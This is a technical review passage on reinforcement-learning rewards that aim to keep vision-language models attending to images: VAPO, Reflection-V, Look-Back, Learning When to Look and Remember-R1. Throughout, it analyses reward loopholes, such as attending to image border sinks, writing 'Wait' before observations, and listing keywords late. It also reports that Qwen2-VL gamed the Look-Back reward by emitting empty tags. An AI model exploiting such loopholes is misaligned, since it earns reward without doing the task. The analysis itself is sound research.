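VAPO (vision-anchored policy optimization), the training method in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, rewards the model for judging claims about the image correctly. It turns the paper's test with inserted claims into part of the training:

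1. GPT-5 writes ten true and ten false claims about each training image.
2. The model reasons to an answer as usual.
3. The software cuts copies of the trace at 20 random positions, adds a claim to each, and has the model judge it with a "yes" or "no".
4. The model earns a reward for correct judgements, and later ones count for more.

If $s_k$ is 1 when the model judges claim $k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $a_k$ is the claim's position in a trace of $T$ tokens, the perception reward is

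$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

A claim at the end of the trace counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. If a trace has four claims, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through, a model earns 0.63 if it gets only the last one wrong and 0.85 if it gets only the first one wrong.

The perception reward has a weight of 0.1 and applies only when the final answer is correct. Without that condition, a model could earn the reward by writing a trivially short trace and judging the claims before its visual grounding declines.

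The paper reports average gains of 2–4% over strong baselines. VAPO's 7B model beat the best earlier reasoning model by 2.0 points across six mathematical benchmarks and 3.2 across four general ones. Its lead fell to 1.6 points in a comparison that included three more reasoning models. These models had different training data, so ordinary GRPO trained on VAPO's data is a better control. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model, GRPO averaged 51.5 over ten benchmarks and VAPO averaged 55.9. With Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO averaged 64.9 over six benchmarks and VAPO averaged 68.8. Judging a claim takes one output token, so VAPO added only 28 minutes to almost 19 hours of training.

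The researchers varied the claims in smaller experiments with 5,000 training examples:

| Training | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.0 |
| Claims that don't depend on visual details | 49.8 |
| Claims related to the question | 50.6 |
| Standard claims, only in the first 60% of the trace | 51.8 |
| Standard claims, only in the last 60% | 52.4 |
| Standard claims throughout | 52.5 |

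Training on claims the model can judge without looking closely at the image produced less than a quarter of the gain, so the improvement depends on the visual content of the claims and not merely on answering extra questions. Claims related to the question also produced a smaller gain, probably because the model can often judge them from what it has already written.

It's less clear that VAPO works by preventing visual forgetting. Claims in the first 60% of the trace produced 2.8 of the 3.5 points gained, even though most forgetting should happen later. Going from 1 to 20 claims also helped traces under 300 tokens slightly more (4.8 points) than longer ones (4.5 points). If VAPO mainly prevented forgetting, which grows with trace length, the longer traces should have gained more.

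Other results do suggest that late perception matters. With the full training data, giving later claims more weight raised the average from 53.8 to 55.9. The trained model's accuracy also kept rising as it reasoned longer, instead of peaking early. VAPO probably improves perception throughout the trace, with some extra benefit near the end. The traces averaged only 284 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

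After training, the model judged about 90% of the claims correctly wherever they appeared in the trace, while the base model's accuracy fell close to chance. Because the model had practised this task, the 90% may overstate how well it uses the image in its own reasoning. But its accuracy on ordinary questions also rose, and visual replay no longer helped it, as one would expect if it were already using the image well.

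### Does rewarding attention work?

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* also tested a reward for attention in place of the perception reward and found almost no benefit. Over six benchmarks, ordinary GRPO averaged 51.6, the attention reward 51.8 and the perception reward 56.0. The attention reward lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on Geometry3k, and its largest gain was 1.6 points on HallusionBench. This seems to contradict Jian and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

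| | Reflection-V | The attention reward tested against VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | The ratio of late to early attention | The image's average share over the whole trace |
| Layers | Last only | All |
| Weight in the total reward | 0.5 | 0.1, if the same as for the perception reward |
| Example traces beforehand | Tested with and without | None |
| Average gain over the same training without it | 1.2 points with example traces, 0.8 without | 0.2 points |

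The two experiments' results are closer than they first appear. Without example traces, the attention reward raised accuracy on MMMU, the only benchmark in both experiments, by 0.8 points for Jian and colleagues and 0.7 points for the VAPO researchers. The mathematical benchmarks gained least in both experiments. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of benchmarks, and it is still unclear whether the benefit is small or close to zero.

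Jian and colleagues suggest that the example traces teach the model how to increase its attention to the image, which makes the reward more effective. Their results fit this, since the gain from the reward rose from 0.8 to 1.2 points in the 7B model and from 0.7 to 1.2 in the 3B model. The VAPO researchers started from a model that had not been trained on such examples.

The weights given to these attention rewards may also matter. The VAPO researchers report that the image's share of attention usually lies between 0 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.1, their attention reward would usually add at most 0.03 to a correct answer's reward, far less than the 1 point for being correct. Jian and colleagues' reward adds 0.15 when the ratio is 0.3.

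The weight makes no difference, however, when every answer in a GRPO group is correct. If all answers also have the right format and $v_i$ is the attention reward of answer $i$, then its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(c + \lambda v_i) - (c + \lambda \bar{v})}{\lambda\,\text{std}(v)} = \frac{v_i - \bar{v}}{\text{std}(v)}$$

where $c$ is the part of the reward that all the answers share. The weight $\lambda$ cancels out. On easy questions, therefore, even a weak attention reward pushes the model towards whichever answer had the most attention to the image. The low weight can't be the whole explanation for the poor result anyway, because the perception reward gained 4.4 points in the same comparison.

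Neither attention reward measures how the model uses the image, so a model could increase its reward without seeing any better. It could attend more to attention sinks along the image's border, since both rewards count every image token equally. It could also describe irrelevant details after solving the problem. In the triangle problem, adding "The triangle is drawn in black, with A at the top" after the correct answer of 40° would probably raise late attention without changing the answer.

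Jian and colleagues' ratio has two further loopholes. A model can raise it by attending less to the image in the first half of the trace or by writing a shorter trace. If the image's share of attention declines as $100/(100+t)$, the ratio is about 0.71 for a trace of 100 tokens and about 0.46 for one of 400. Reflection-V doesn't seem to have used the first loophole, because its attention to the image started higher than the base model's. Comparing the lengths of its traces with and without the reward would show whether it used the second.

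The VAPO paper offers two explanations. The first is that attention doesn't show whether a model uses visual features effectively, so forcing it up may disrupt what the base model has learned. The second is that higher attention isn't always better, so rewarding it without a limit may make training unstable. Both are plausible, but the paper tests neither directly.

### Rewarding the habit of looking back

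*Look-Back* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for writing a passage, enclosed in "back" tags, in which it rechecks the image. The software doesn't insert the image again.

They first asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write such passages without training it to do so. Average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 50.3, although the model wrote a recheck for only 62% of the questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 3.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain.

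To make the model recheck more reliably, they first fine-tuned it on its own traces, into which GPT-o4-mini had inserted rechecks. These rechecks confirmed correct answers and corrected wrong ones. In one version, the model rechecks partway through its reasoning, and in the other, it rechecks after reaching a preliminary answer.

They then used GRPO with a format score of 1 for a trace with a recheck, 0.667 for an ordinary trace and 0 for anything else. This score has a weight of 0.1, so a recheck adds only 0.033 to the reward. As with the attention reward, that small bonus can still determine which answers training favors when all the answers in a group are correct.

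| Version | Mathematics | Perception | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5 | 74.2 | 61.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 53.9 | 77.5 | 65.7 |
| Look-Back, recheck during reasoning | 55.5 | 79.6 | 67.6 |
| Look-Back, recheck after a preliminary answer | 56.4 | 78.3 | 67.3 |

Look-Back scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher overall than ordinary GRPO. Without the fine-tuning stage, both versions still averaged 66.7, so the format reward alone produced at least half of the gain. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning lowered the average to about 58.5, below the original model, so copying the form of a recheck was evidently not enough to make it useful.

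The reward checks only that the tags are present. When Yang, Niu and colleagues trained the weaker Qwen2-VL in the same way, it learned to earn the reward by writing the opening and closing tags with nothing between them. They suspect that Qwen2-VL could not recheck an image before this training, so the reward had no useful behaviour to strengthen.

In the trained Qwen2.5-VL, attention to the image rose during the rechecks and focused on the relevant objects, such as the bicycles the model was counting. But these are selected examples, and the gain could also come from reasoning through the problem twice. ReGround's control, which had no image in the second round, suggests that the Second pass alone can account for about half of such a gain.

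Reflection-V, VAPO and Look-Back can be compared fairly directly, because all three started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and have an ordinary GRPO version as a control. They also share two mathematical benchmarks:

| Method | MathVista, ordinary GRPO | MathVista, full method | MathVision, ordinary GRPO | MathVision, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-V | 69.8 | 73.3 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| VAPO | 70.6 | 75.6 | 26.1 | 31.9 |
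| Look-Back, recheck during reasoning | 70.9 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| Look-Back, recheck after a preliminary answer | 70.9 | 72.3 | 26.8 | 30.3 |

The controls have similar scores, which makes the differences in gains more credible. Look-Back gained the least on both benchmarks, as one might expect, since anything between two tags can satisfy its reward. Reflection-V, VAPO and Look-Back all used information from stronger models that had examined the training images, so this help alone doesn't explain why the first two gained more. The training problems also differed. MathVista has only about 1,000 questions, so a one-point gap there means little.

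### Learning when to look

A fixed schedule may make the model look when it has nothing to check and miss the moments when it does. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Look*, treat timing as a skill to be learned separately from reasoning. They use a vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL and train it in three steps:

1. The model learns to reason from difficult text-only problems.
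2. It learns from traces with short observations of the image. A stronger model adds these observations wherever a step needs visual evidence, leaving the original logic unchanged.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards it for making observations at suitable moments, as well as for correct answers, correct format and reasonable length.

Yang, Gao and colleagues start with text because, they argue, multimodal training data is often too easy to teach good reasoning. They also expect reinforcement learning to refine only abilities that the model already has. Text-only traces may teach models to ignore images, and the observations in the second step are meant to tie the reasoning to the image before that happens.

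The timing reward looks for words that suggest uncertainty or a new step, such as "wait", "however", "first" and "verify". Suppose a trace contains $m$ observations and $c$ of them come right after a sentence with such a word. The reward is

$$R_{\text{pivot}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c}{m} - \lambda \max\left(0,\ c - 0.5m\right)\right)$$

The subtracted term is meant to stop the model from placing every observation after one of these words. But once $c$ exceeds half of $m$, each further match adds $1/m$ to the reward and subtracts $\lambda$, so the penalty discourages extra matches only if the trace has more than $1/\lambda$ observations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and four observations, matching two gives a reward of 0.5 and matching all four gives 0.8, so matching every observation is still the best strategy.

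Some evidence suggests that these words mark good moments to look at the image. Xu and colleagues found high uncertainty at words such as "however" and "wait", and hallucinations often followed. But the reward detects the words themselves, so the model can learn to write "Wait" before every observation, even when it is not uncertain. Words like "first" also appear in almost any structured solution.

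The timing reward also does not depend on whether an observation is true. In the triangle problem, "Let me verify. Angle ADB is 90°" would receive the same timing reward as the correct value, 100°. Only the reward for the final answer would penalize the error.

### Rewarding the trace itself

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, object that VAPO rewards the model's judgement of inserted claims, and that this judgement may differ from how the model uses the image in its own reasoning. They instead reward features of the model's original reasoning trace.

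They used another vision-language model to annotate the ViRL39K dataset, which VAPO also used, and checked the annotations by hand. The resulting 38,657 examples each have a list of visual keywords, such as "cube" or "leftmost bar", and boxes around the parts of the image needed to answer the question. The model receives three rewards in addition to the one for a correct answer:

- The vocabulary reward counts how many of the keywords appear in the trace. A keyword counts for more if its last mention comes later.
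- The memory reward compares the image's share of last-layer attention at the start and end of the trace.
- The key-region reward measures how much of the attention on the image falls inside the boxes, with more weight on later tokens.

If $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ are the average shares over the opening and closing stretches of the trace, the memory reward is

$$r_{\text{mem}} = 1 + (\mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}})$$

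This resembles Jian and colleagues' ratio and has the same loophole. A trace whose share falls from 0.30 to 0.25 scores 0.95, while a trace that barely attends to the image, with a constant share of 0.05, scores 1. The key-region reward can't fix this because it depends on how image attention is distributed, not on its amount, but it does discourage the model from raising its image attention by attending to sinks along the border.

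The vocabulary reward is also easy to exploit, since a model could list the keywords in its last sentence. Chen, Tang and colleagues based this reward on their finding that correct responses mention about 21 keywords on average and incorrect ones about 12 or 13. But a model that has understood the picture will mention more of what it shows, so rewarding mentions won't necessarily improve its understanding.

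Reflection-V and VAPO give their visual rewards only for correct answers, but Remember-R1 adds all four of its rewards with equal weight, so a wrong answer can receive a higher total reward than a correct one. For example, a wrong answer with visual rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 gets 2.4, while a correct answer with visual rewards of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 gets 2.3, including 1 for being correct.

Remember-R1 nevertheless averaged higher than Qwen2.5-VL across seven benchmarks, scoring 57.6 versus 52.4 at 3B and 62.2 versus 58.3 at 7B. These gains include any improvement that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

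Some baseline scores also look low. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 51.9 on MathVista in this comparison but 62.3 in Jian and colleagues' table. Remember-R1-3B scored 65.5, which is 13.6 points above the first baseline score but only 3.2 above the second. Jian and colleagues' own 3B model reached 63.9 with ordinary GRPO.

Remember-R1's attention to the image still declined, but more slowly, especially in the middle and later parts of the trace. Its training had directly rewarded attention to the image, as Reflection-V's had.
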